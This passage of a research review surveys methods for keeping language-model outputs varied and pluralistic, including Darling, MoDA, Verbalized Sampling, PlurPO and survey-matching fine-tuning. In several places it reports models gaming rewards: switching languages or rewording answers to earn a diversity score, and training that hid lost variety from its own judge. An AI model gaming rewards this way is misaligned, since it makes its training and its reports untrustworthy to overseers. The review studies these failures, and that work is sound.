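| | Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

In the small model, GRPO more than halved the number of distinct answers, while Darling left it close to where it started. The large model had less variety to begin with, and Darling raised its number of distinct answers by 44% over the starting assistant. The comparison doesn't include the base models, so it can't show how much of their variety Darling restored.

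Part of Darling's gain in quality over GRPO in the table comes from leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When Li and colleagues also left it out of GRPO, the small model's win rate rose to 52.6%, which cut Darling's lead from 6.5 points to 2.6. The number of distinct answers rose only to 2.28, so the change alone does little for diversity. It matters a lot when the reward includes diversity, because Darling with the division produced only 3.35 distinct answers.

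NoveltyBench is not an independent test of Darling, because its classifier and the one in Darling's reward were trained on the same human labels. An example from the Darling paper shows why this matters. A user asks for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet and adds that they don't need the reasoning. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. The Darling version suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several sentences of the reasoning the user declined. Li and colleagues describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but a shopper would probably call them the same suggestion.

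Mathematics is a better test because the classifier doesn't determine whether a problem is solved, so rewording a failed solution can't raise the score. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on four sets of competition problems. After GRPO, it solved 23.4% of the problems on the first attempt and 53.4% within 128 attempts. After Darling, it solved 26.9% and 61.0%. On HMMT, the hardest set, it solved 26.7% within 128 attempts after GRPO and 39.2% after Darling.

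When a count of unusual four-word sequences replaced the classifier, first-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%, slightly below GRPO's. The model had often earned the diversity reward by switching to another language or commenting on the problem's difficulty.

### Evening out the good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues change the training target instead of comparing answers with each other. They rescale the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to all good answers, including correct ones that were rare before training.

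The KL formula gives the size of the adjustment needed. If an unusual proof starts out 300 times as rare as the usual one, it needs an extra reward of β·log(300), or about 0.29 when β is 0.05, to become equally likely. This bonus depends on how likely an answer was before training, not on its distance from other answers, so a model can't get it by exploiting flaws in an embedding or a classifier. The quality score has to be reliable, though, because the bonus would also raise the probability of rare answers that the scorer wrongly accepts.

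GX-Chen and colleagues report that rescaling improved both diversity and performance in language models and in models that write chemical structures. It worked with a KL penalty in either direction, and neither direction worked without rescaling. But rescaling can't help with answers that never come up in training, and a proof with a probability of 0.1% is missing from about 98% of groups of sixteen samples.

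### Six roles in one model

*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) describes MoDA, a method that trains a model to answer in six numbered roles. During training, MoDA puts one role at a time in the system prompt, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", and collects one answer from each. Each answer's diversity reward is its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. If two roles give the same answer, both answers get a diversity reward of zero, even if the other four are all different.

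An answer earns the diversity reward only if it also meets a quality threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers had the original model write five answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and chose a value somewhat above the lowest score. An answer below the original model's average can therefore still pass. Separate penalties discourage long answers, changes of language and mentions of the role. After training, a user can run a prompt under several roles to get varied answers, or leave the role out to get an ordinary one.

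When the researchers asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the original Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades and the trained model named 40. On a held-out set of open-ended prompts, the mean embedding distance between answers rose from 0.132 to 0.482. The role instructions account for only part of the change, since training produced 77% more embedding diversity than giving the untrained model the same instructions. But "You are role 3" contains no request for unusual answers, so this result compares training with a weak prompt.

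The choice of measure matters because the reward was itself an embedding distance. The researchers also report scores from a discriminator, a small network trained on labels for whether one answer implies another. For Llama-3.1-8B, average embedding distance over four benchmarks rose from 0.312 to 0.390, but the average discriminator score was 0.464 both before and after training. For Qwen, the average discriminator score rose from 0.427 to 0.482, so it became more varied on a measure that training had not directly rewarded. The count of blue shades is also independent of the reward, and is easier to interpret.

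MoDA's reported gain in quality is harder to interpret. Qwen's average score on seven tests of general ability rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but those tests used no role in the prompt, while the diversity scores come from prompts with roles. Two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, account for more than four fifths of the rise. The untrained model already did far better on both when it could reason before answering, so training may have recovered ability that the test setting had suppressed. On the three benchmarks that rated the varied answers, quality rose on one and fell on two.

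With reasoning switched on, the trained Qwen scored much higher on diversity, but the drawbacks were also clearer. Its mean embedding distance reached 0.909 on the open-ended prompts, so its answers to the same question were almost unrelated, which is more variety than most questions need. On NoveltyBench, distance rose to 0.800 while the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The original Qwen names *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model names a different book in each of its six roles, but four of the titles contain "night" (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*). An embedding distance between whole answers could easily miss that repetition.

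The same researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with Darling, with much weaker results than Li and colleagues had with Llama. With Darling's original choice of training data, embedding distance on the open-ended prompts rose only to 0.185, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 82% to 55%. DivPO, a version of DPO that trains a model to prefer an unusual good answer to a more ordinary one, reached 0.274. Li and colleagues, by contrast, had found Darling well ahead of DivPO. Neither ranking is reliable, because each team trained its competitors' models itself and measured diversity in much the same way as its own reward did.

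*PRISM* (2026), an October paper unrelated to the dataset of contested questions with the same name, also holds that users should be able to get variety on demand. It reports that exposing reinforcement learning to several kinds of correct answer preserves diversity during training on mathematics and code.

### Protecting the choice of subject

Annotation-anchored training, which Springer and colleagues published in May 2026, separates what a model writes about from how it writes, and lets fine-tuning change only how it writes. The method does not use a diversity reward.

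The separation begins in pretraining. A language model labels each passage of the training text with short notes on details such as its topic, characters and location. A new model then learns to predict both the notes and the passage that follows. In fine-tuning, each example contains a prompt, notes and an answer, but the training program ignores errors on the notes. The model therefore learns to write a good answer that fits the notes, with almost no pressure to change which notes it would choose. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes notes, such as a location of Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, then a story to match. The researchers removed the notes before measuring diversity.

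They trained models of three sizes from scratch and gave them the same "Once upon a time" test they gave Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The scores below are the average entropy of eight features that an LLM labelled in each story. A higher score means the features vary more.

| Weights | Base model | Ordinary SFT | With annotations | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
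| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper highlights the best of the three figures, 85%. Even 56% is a large effect, and it came with little loss of ability. On nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest annotated model averaged 62.3%, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT.

In a second experiment, Springer and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data, using sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics equally. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more topics wrote more varied stories. Because the fine-tuning method stayed the same while the range of topics changed, this is good evidence that training on a narrow range of examples makes a model's output less varied. The variety of the annotated models' stories depended much less on the variety of the training set.

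The training didn't reward high diversity scores, but the test isn't fully independent of the method, because the same Qwen model wrote the training annotations and labelled the finished stories, and both sets of labels include features such as location. The annotated models also generally gave more varied responses to three sets of chat prompts, where the researchers measured diversity by embedding distance instead of labels.

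The method's main limitation is that it can't restore diversity in a model already pretrained without annotations. When Springer and colleagues used annotations only in fine-tuning, diversity stayed close to that of ordinary SFT. Nobody has tried the method on a model of commercial size or followed it with preference training.

A change to the SFT penalty is easier to adopt. Ordinary SFT keeps pushing down the score of every word except the one in the example. Suppose the example says "red" and "blue" would also fit. *TS2* (Xu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) trains with sparsemax, a function that gives "red" a probability of 100% as soon as its score is one point ahead. Training then stops pushing "blue" down. When the model answers users, it switches back to softmax, which turns a one-point lead into 73% for "red" and 27% for "blue" if those are the only two options.

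In a real vocabulary, thousands of unsuitable words would keep some probability too, so Xu and colleagues add a penalty on words that sparsemax has ruled out. Once "red" is the only word left, this penalty becomes the ordinary SFT loss and pushes "blue" down, so the penalty's weight determines how much variety remains. They report gains in accuracy and diversity for a Llama and a Qwen model. On some benchmarks they count the best of several attempts, which favours a varied model over one that is reliable on the first try.

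### Novelty in a long conversation

These experiments all compare separate answers to one prompt. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that talk to each other keep finding new topics. They put three copies of a model in a conversation with no set topic for 200 to 1,000 rounds and measured how far the conversation's meaning moved from the first ten rounds. The models kept using new words, but their subject matter soon stopped moving further from where it began.

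One of the 13 remedies tested rewarded novelty. At each step, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote six candidate replies. A reply scored higher the less it resembled the previous two rounds, the other speakers' current replies and the first three rounds. A method based on GRPO updated the model during the conversation, and a KL penalty kept it close to the original model.

Most of the rise in diversity came from one early jump. Distance measured from the first ten rounds was 0.403 higher than in conversations without the reward. When Kong and colleagues measured from rounds 11 to 20 instead, the difference shrank to 0.094 and was no longer statistically significant. There is no clear evidence that exploration continued after the jump, even though the test measured much the same thing as the reward.

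The text also became incoherent. One conversation turned into variations on "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with fragments of code. The three rewarded conversations ended up further apart from one another than ordinary ones, but only because each had settled on its own kind of nonsense. Unlike the rewards in Darling and MoDA, this one included no score for quality, and the KL penalty wasn't enough to keep the replies readable. The experiment shows that rewarding novelty alone can fail badly. Nobody has tested whether rewarding novelty and quality together would also fail over 200 rounds.

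Prompts did no better in these conversations. Kong and colleagues tried six alternative prompts, including an explicit request for diversity, and none reliably increased it. But with three conversations per condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the loss of diversity to raters' preference for familiar text. They propose a remedy that needs no training, called Verbalized Sampling. Instead of prompting the model with "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each.

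They argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. If asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke, but the most typical reply to a request for a range of jokes with probabilities is a plausible range. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states this way, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. A model asked for one state at a time mostly repeated California and Texas.

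Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes with models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Diversity, measured by embedding distance, was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with a direct request. Larger models gained more. The simplest version of the prompt lowered writing quality somewhat, though less in larger models. A version that asks the model to think first avoided the loss in those models.

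People noticed the difference too. Raters judged how dissimilar pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list produced more than 90% of the gain for jokes, so the probabilities hardly mattered there. The gain for stories seems to have come from the probabilities, since the list alone had almost no effect.

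*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent test, was less favourable to Verbalized Sampling. It compared prompts on a set of simple questions, scoring how well up to 50 answers from a model covered the possibilities. GPT-4o scored 89.8% with the paper's own plain list prompt and 68.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. A small Llama model scored 88.6% and 79.2%. Adding a request for probabilities to the plain list prompt raised Llama's score by about one point and lowered GPT-4o's by more than five, so the rest of the wording evidently mattered more than the probabilities. The test used short factual lists, not stories, so the result doesn't contradict the human ratings.

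Variety from a prompt can be useful for making training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition-style mathematics problems with each prompt, then fine-tuned small models on the problems. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8% without this fine-tuning, 30.6% with problems requested one at a time, 34.3% with problems from plain lists and 36.1% with problems from Verbalized Sampling. Training on the repetitive problems requested one at a time therefore made the models worse. Accuracy on tests written by others is a good check on a diversity method because it doesn't depend on how diversity is defined.

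With this method, the model writes all five answers in one reply, so it can avoid repeating earlier ones. If thirty pupils each ask for one story, the software has to request five stories for each pupil and pick one at random. If it always showed the first, much of the benefit could disappear. Writing five stories to use one also takes more computation than using a model trained to be varied, which needs to write only one.

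### Do the findings on prompting conflict?

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* concludes from its tests of Olmo 3 that inference alone cannot fix the loss of diversity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can mitigate it. Springer and colleagues found that prompts designed to elicit variety raised it but left post-trained models short of their base models. The studies did not all measure the same thing:

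| Study | Answers compared | What counts as variety | Change made without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Sixteen separate replies | Embeddings, word sequences, contradictions | No reasoning before the answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Thirty answers, five to a reply | Embeddings, human ratings | A prompt for five answers with probabilities |
| Springer and colleagues | Separate replies, or several in one context | Eight labelled features of a story | Brainstorming first, or a request for several different answers |

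The largest difference, shown in the last column, is that the Olmo 3 researchers never asked the model for several different answers. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that switching off reasoning does not restore variety on most tasks. It doesn't show whether a good prompt would.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the difference between raising diversity and restoring it to the base model's level. In Zhang and colleagues' own test on Tulu 3, Verbalized Sampling raised the diversity of the DPO-trained model's poems from 10.8% to about 30%, compared with 45.4% for the base model. The prompt nearly tripled diversity but left it about a third below the base model's level. Springer and colleagues found a similar gap with stories. The two teams' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest, although one team measured embedding distance and the other counted features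 such as names and settings.

Springer and colleagues found that larger post-trained models are mostly less varied, even with diversity-seeking prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that a large model can gain more variety from a prompt than a small one. Both can be true, because a large model that starts out less varied can gain more and still end up less varied than the small one.

A prompt that recovers two thirds of a base model's variety may recover more than two thirds of the useful variety, because some of that variety is weak or off-topic text. None of these comparisons filtered the base model's outputs for quality first.

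The success of prompting also suggests a narrower meaning for "collapse": training has mainly changed what the model writes by default. A model that writes five different stories on request still has the ability to write them. The Olmo 3 researchers are probably right that the default is in the weights, but someone who controls the prompt can override it.

### Where training has met a prompt

Few experiments compare training with prompting directly. MoDA did better than its own role instructions. Li and colleagues varied the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 and found that Darling gave better combinations of quality and diversity than either the original model or GRPO, so raising the temperature is not a substitute for training with Darling. Neither test included a prompt that asks for several different answers.

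Zhang and colleagues came closest to giving prompting a fair test against fine-tuning. They simulated people whom a persuader asks to donate to a children's charity, and compared the donations with those of real participants. One of the simulators was a Llama model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on hundreds of the real dialogues. GPT-4.1 with Verbalized Sampling matched the fine-tuned model on the spread of donations, and DeepSeek-R1 came closer to the real median. Both prompted models still wrote in a more complex style than the participants. They are also much larger than the fine-tuned model, so the result shows that a prompt can make up for a lack of training data, but not which approach is better for a given model.

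To find out whether training does better than a prompt, someone would have to compare three versions of the same assistant: one with a good list prompt, one trained with Darling or MoDA, and one with both. All three should write the same amount of text and be judged on a measure that wasn't part of any training reward, such as human ratings or problems solved. Combining the two may work better than either alone, since a prompt can draw only on what the model's weights still make likely. The MoDA paper says prompts should add to the method's effect, but it doesn't report a test of the combination.

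## Does a more neutral model present more viewpoints?

Training for neutrality can put more viewpoints into each answer. It can also make a model worse at arguing for one of them on request, and it doesn't train the model to make separate answers differ. Whether neutrality and diversity reinforce each other therefore depends on which kind of diversity someone wants.

### Three ways to reflect many views

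Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds of pluralism:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully takes whichever perspective the user requests.
- A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as the members of a chosen population are.

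Suppose a survey finds that 60% of residents want the city to cap rents, 15% want a cap only on older buildings, and 25% want no cap. When asked an open question about rent caps, the balanced model describes all three positions. The matching model picks one position at random, with probabilities equal to the survey shares, and argues for it.

| | Cap | Older buildings only | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
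| Residents who hold this view | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Balanced model: answers that describe it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced model: choices when it must pick one | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Matching model: answers that argue for it | 60% | 15% | 25% |

The balanced model is Overton-pluralistic but doesn't match the population, because when it has to pick one view, it never picks the one that a quarter of residents hold. The matching model's answers, taken together, reflect the city's views, but each user reads only one position. The table doesn't show whether either model could write a good essay against the cap on request, which steerable pluralism requires.

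Google's training on two-sided answers aimed at something close to Overton pluralism. Tests with paired requests check whether a model is equally steerable to two sides. Output diversity is closest to distributional pluralism, but a model can match the distribution of opinion and still score low on diversity. If 95% of residents wanted a cap, a model that matched them would give nearly the same answer every time. The fall in Olmo 3's semantic diversity on contested questions could be a loss of distributional pluralism, a gain in Overton pluralism, or both.

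### Training for more views in each answer

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used GRPO to train small models to include more viewpoints even when the prompt doesn't request them. Each training question came with at least five reference viewpoints, drawn largely from a dataset that a language model wrote and people reviewed. The reward depended mainly on the share of these viewpoints that an answer covered. Each viewpoint in the answer could match only one reference viewpoint, so a model couldn't earn credit twice for the same point.

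A smaller part of the reward favours answers whose viewpoints differ from one another. Without this part, one 3-billion-parameter model's answers kept getting longer during training. On questions with five reference viewpoints, the model scored 91% for distinctness, compared with 98% with this part included.

The table shows how well answers covered the reference viewpoints on two tests. The first uses questions like those in training, and the second is a separate benchmark. The scales differ, but higher is better on both.

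| Model | Similar questions | Separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with a prompt for many views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, without that prompt | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, with a prompt for many views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

For Qwen, training worked much better than the prompt on both tests. But the trained model led GPT-5.4 only on questions like those in training, so some of that lead probably came from learning the style of the reference viewpoints.

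This reward scores each answer on its own, so sixteen identical answers could all get full marks. Separate answers became more alike in the alignment training that Lake and colleagues studied, but Fu and colleagues do not report whether the same happened in their training.

A model that presents more views in every answer can be less useful to a user who wants only one. Google's fully trained model became more Overton-pluralistic but less steerable, as its reply about factory farming showed. The Center for AI Safety's reward penalises hedging and favours steerability instead.

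### Can the model still take the other side?

Training a model towards one side damages steerability more directly. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each run favoured one end of a cultural scale, such as individualism over collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that end on nearly all new questions.

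The models also became worse at choosing the other end when the prompt told them to. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, there were almost no questions on which Llama 3.1 could follow the instructions for both ends. In most failures, the models also could not identify which option matched the requested view.

Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama models only to identify the matching option. The models regained the ability to take either side on request, with steerability rising to 95%, but their default answers did not become more varied, and they still chose the trained side on 90% of questions. The identification prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, which may account for some of the recovery. The study did not include a model trained for neutrality, so we can't tell from it whether learning to give both sides has a similar drawback.

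### A neutral answer with one viewpoint in it

A model can also avoid taking a stance without presenting more viewpoints. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, published in October 2026, is about models that side with users in personal matters. For comparison, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to be neutral. The model wrote ten answers to each prompt, and for five of them it was instructed not to endorse or criticise the user. An LLM judge labelled the answers, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the neutral ones.

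The test prompts were either general requests for advice or statements of intent to cause harm. The table shows the share of answers that the judge labelled neutral.

| Model | Advice | Harmful intent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.9% | 32.6% |
| Trained to be neutral | 45.4% | 96.1% |

On the harmful prompts, the neutral model often accepted the user's framing and validated the user's feelings, and it did both significantly more often than the pluralistic model described below. One user wrote that he didn't really love his girlfriend and had cheated on her. The model replied, "Your feelings are valid", and told him that hard times didn't define his worth. The judge checked for a verdict on the user's action, and the reply didn't give one. But it considered only his side of the situation and left out his girlfriend's.

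The researchers' alternative, Pluralistic Preference Optimization (PlurPO), also considers other people affected by the user's request. A frozen copy of the model lists these people and keeps the three most relevant. For a user who wanted AI to write his conference reviews, they were the papers' authors, the conference official handling the reviews, and the user's partner. The model being trained writes ten possible answers, some from these people's perspectives. The frozen copy then plays the role of the user and each of the others, accepting or vetoing each answer. A variant of DPO trains the model to favor answers that everyone accepts over answers that anyone vetoes.

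These are the paper's main results:

| Test | Before | After PlurPO |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: gap between the model's and people's endorsement rates | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Harmful intent: endorses the user | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Reddit users judged the poster wrong: model sides with the poster | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Each party tells the same story: model clears both | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The endorsement rates in the first two rows exclude answers without an explicit stance, which makes the change harder to interpret. For Qwen3-8B on the harmful prompts, the rate fell from 52.3% to 2.8%. Out of 1,000 answers, explicit endorsements fell from about 80 to 24, while explicit criticisms rose from about 73 to 831, so the model changed mainly by criticizing more often.

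On the advice questions, many of the model's answers still implicitly endorsed the user after PlurPO. Subtracting the shares of the judge's other three labels suggests that about 85% of the original model's answers did so, compared with 66% after PlurPO and roughly half of the human answers. PlurPO also made the model more likely to condemn Reddit posters whom other users had judged not to be at fault.

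Telling the original model to consider the people affected cut its endorsement rate on harmful prompts to 12.7%. PlurPO lowered the rate further, but the instruction achieved much of the same reduction without training.

PlurPO uses several perspectives to choose its training examples, but the finished model usually gives a single verdict on harmful conduct. According to the paper, the model's outputs are not intended to represent the range of opinion. Fewer viewpoints can be better, because a clear objection may be more useful than a balanced survey to someone who has just described hurting another person.

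### A wrong "cannot be determined"

Avoiding a stance is an error when the answer is available. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. Some of its questions leave out the necessary information, so the correct response is that the answer cannot be determined. Others provide it. For example, a passage might say that a young man and an old man both tried a new phone, and that the young man could not unlock it. A model that says it can't tell who had trouble avoids the stereotype about old people but gets the question wrong.

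In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports 72.4% accuracy on questions with a stated answer, compared with 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6. The drop came almost entirely from Sonnet 5 choosing "cannot be determined". The system card does not attribute this to neutrality training, and the two models differ in many other ways, so the result isn't evidence that neutrality training causes such errors. It does suggest that testing on questions with a clear answer is a useful check when training a model to be neutral.

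### When the evidence favours one side

If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, an answer with one paragraph for each side would look balanced but mislead the user. Overton pluralism risks this false balance because someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree".

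Because of the second "or" in the definition, a false claim can qualify as reasonable if enough people believe it. Developers may add restrictions, such as for safety, but the definition includes no rule for handling popular errors. As one remedy, the paper proposes stating how much support or certainty each answer has. That would help with vaccines, though the paper noted in 2024 that models struggled to express certainty well. A reward that only counts viewpoints, like the one Fu and colleagues used, doesn't train a model to do this.

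Matching a model's answers to a population's views has a similar problem. If a fifth of the public believed a falsehood, a model that matched the public would assert it in a fifth of its answers on that subject.

The usual reply is that models should be neutral only on contested values and should answer factual questions as the evidence supports. Google's researchers and Stray et al. both limited their topics in roughly this way. The rule works well for the factual question of whether vaccines cause autism and for the value question of whether a city should put tenants' security above owners' freedom.

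Many political questions involve disputes about both facts and values. People can use evidence to judge whether a rent cap reduces building, but how much lost building they would accept to protect current tenants depends on their values. A model could answer well by weighing the evidence on the first question and staying neutral on the second. But people who disagree about the cap often disagree about its effects too, and may see an accurate summary of the research as taking sides.

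It is also unclear whose disagreement makes a question contested. In some countries, a developer who relied on public polls would classify climate change as contested, while one who relied on a survey of climate scientists would not. Stanford HAI's point that neutrality depends on the observer applies to the choice of contested questions as much as to the answers. A developer can't avoid this choice, because every answer treats a question as either open or settled. Publishing the list of contested questions, with reasons, would at least let outsiders see how the developer chose them.

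### Training for the spread of opinion

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest test of training a model to match a population. It used 3,229 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. Each training prompt named a group, such as people living in the South, and the target was the share of that group who chose each option. If 40% had chosen "very likely", training pushed the model's probability for that option towards 40%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the most popular option would have pushed that option's probability towards 100%.

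The researchers measured the remaining error by how much probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, to match the real responses. A lower error is better. The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B, averaged over 22 groups, on Pew surveys left out of training and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

| Prediction | New Pew surveys | General Social Survey |
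|---|---|---|
| Every option equally likely | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Untrained model, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Random sample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row is a practical limit, because even a random sample of the same people differs slightly from the whole group. Fine-tuning closed about 41% of the gap between the best prompt and that limit on the new Pew surveys, and about half of it on the General Social Survey. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights also did better than the 70-billion-weight model without fine-tuning. These results are good evidence that the fine-tuning generalises to new questions and works better than the prompts the researchers tried.

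The test is still very different from ordinary use of an assistant, because the model only assigns probabilities to lettered options for a group named in the prompt. A model could do that well and still write the same essay every time someone asks about rents.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained base models on a wider range of material, including poems, random numbers and individual people's opinions. In 21 comparisons, covering seven new datasets and three model families, the trained models matched the target distribution better than the base models in 10, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The model developers' own instruction-tuned versions did worse than the base models in 20.

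This training also increased output diversity. On prompts with many valid answers, the trained Gemma model gave an average of about 40 different valid answers per 100 requested, compared with about 6 from the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The trained models generally did worse than the instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability, so they cannot yet replace an assistant.

Training on survey answers can have side effects. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The average distance between its answers and those of Pew respondents fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 on test questions afterwards, though choosing a better temperature alone reduced it to 0.17. The fine-tuned model also did worse on a test of general knowledge. A second copy, trained on short answers from the game show *Family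 Feud*, told a wider variety of jokes but consistently left out the punchlines.

Developers also have to choose which population a model should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that developers state whether they mean a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. For example, a general assistant has users in both Texas and California, but a model matched to the views of Texans would not match those of Californians.

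Dierking and colleagues propose a way to combine a target spread of views with ordinary reward training. Their method, stance-distribution matching, adds a penalty when the model's mix of stances moves away from a target that the developer chooses. In theory, the best mix is

p*(s) ∝ p_R(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α

Here p_R(s) is the share of answers with stance s that reward training alone would produce, and q(s) is the target share. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the new penalty is stronger. If reward training alone would make 92% of answers favour a rent cap and the target is 60%, the share is 81% with α at 0.5 and 65% with α at 0.9.

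In a preliminary test on written answers, the method moved a Llama model towards the rewarded side of one cultural scale and brought its stances on another scale closer to the target. To save computation, the method pools stances across all the questions on a scale. A model could therefore hit a 60% target by always taking one side on 60% of the questions and the other side on the rest, so someone who asked the same question about rents sixteen times could still get sixteen arguments for the same side.

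## How can a change in behaviour be told from a change in style?

A change in behaviour alters what an answer contains or what the model decides, such as which claims it makes, which option it picks, how a story turns out or which method it uses to solve a problem. Changes in how the answer reads, through its wording, hedges, tone or layout, are changes in style.

If training teaches a model to end every essay on rent caps with "others see this differently", that is a change of style. Its behaviour has changed if it starts giving the builders' best argument as readily as the tenants'. A change in behaviour should also appear when someone asks for a debate speech, a table or a vote on a council motion, even if the training examples included no such requests.

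Both definitions rely only on what an outsider can observe. An evaluator only has to determine whether the change persists when the wording and format vary, not what the model "really" thinks about rents.

### Why a reward can buy style instead

Training methods such as GRPO can only strengthen differences among the answers a model samples. Sixteen answers to a question about rents will nearly always differ in wording, but much less often in their arguments. Suppose a judge gives two points for adding a missing argument and half a point for a softer phrase. If the argument turns up in one group of answers out of fifty and the softer phrase turns up in every group, training will reward softer phrasing far more often than the added argument. This can happen even with a good judge if its scores depend slightly on wording.

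Rewards that use embeddings have the same weakness. Rewording an answer changes its embedding, so the model can earn a reward for variety by writing the same thing in more ways.

### The same method in new words

Mathematics is a good area in which to study this problem, because people can mostly agree on whether two solutions use the same method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently, or view it differently (for example, with coordinates instead of pure geometry). Annotators with engineering-related degrees labelled 80 pairs of solutions. Each pair had two annotators, who agreed on 80% of the pairs. The LLM judge, GPT-5.2, matched the final labels on 85%.

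The usual diversity measures did much worse. Lee and colleagues reworded solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. Small edits like this made solutions with the same approach score as further apart than original solutions with different approaches, both on embedding distance and on a count of shared two-word sequences. The measures can also make two different methods look alike, because correct solutions to one problem typically share about 61% of their words, since they all restate the question and set up the same quantities.

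The team then trained two small Qwen base models on mathematics, with ordinary GRPO and with three rewards meant to preserve diversity. The table shows the average number of distinct approaches the judge found in sixteen correct solutions to a problem.

| Training | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Reward for embedding distance | 1.85 | 1.51 |
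| Reward for different word sequences | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Reward for different equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

The kind of diversity that matters here is the number of approaches a model uses, and every trained model used fewer than its base model. Two of the three diversity rewards kept slightly more approaches than GRPO did on the smaller model, but all three kept fewer on the larger one.

Rewarding different word sequences did preserve variety in word sequences. The average distance between pairs of solutions can rise because more pairs use different approaches, or because pairs with the same approach differ more in wording. Lee and colleagues separated these effects over the later part of training and found that 80.6% of the gain came from more variation among solutions with the same approach.

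One remedy is to reward different approaches directly. The researchers added a second judge, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, to the training loop. It grouped the correct solutions to each problem by approach, and a solution received a higher reward if fewer others shared its approach. The table shows how far the number of approaches fell below the base model's level, as counted by each judge.

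| Training of the 3-billion-weight model | Judge used in training (Qwen) | Held-out judge (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no diversity reward | −16% | −22% |
| GRPO-style training with the judge's reward | −18% | −38% |

The model trained to vary its approach ended up with less variety than the model trained only to be correct. Two other versions of the reward also did worse than GRPO according to GPT-5.2. The Qwen judge's count was hardly higher than for GRPO in any version, so the model did not learn to make its solutions look much more varied. The training mainly hid a loss of variety that the held-out judge still detected. When Lee and colleagues repeated their judging with Claude Sonnet 5, their conclusions held.

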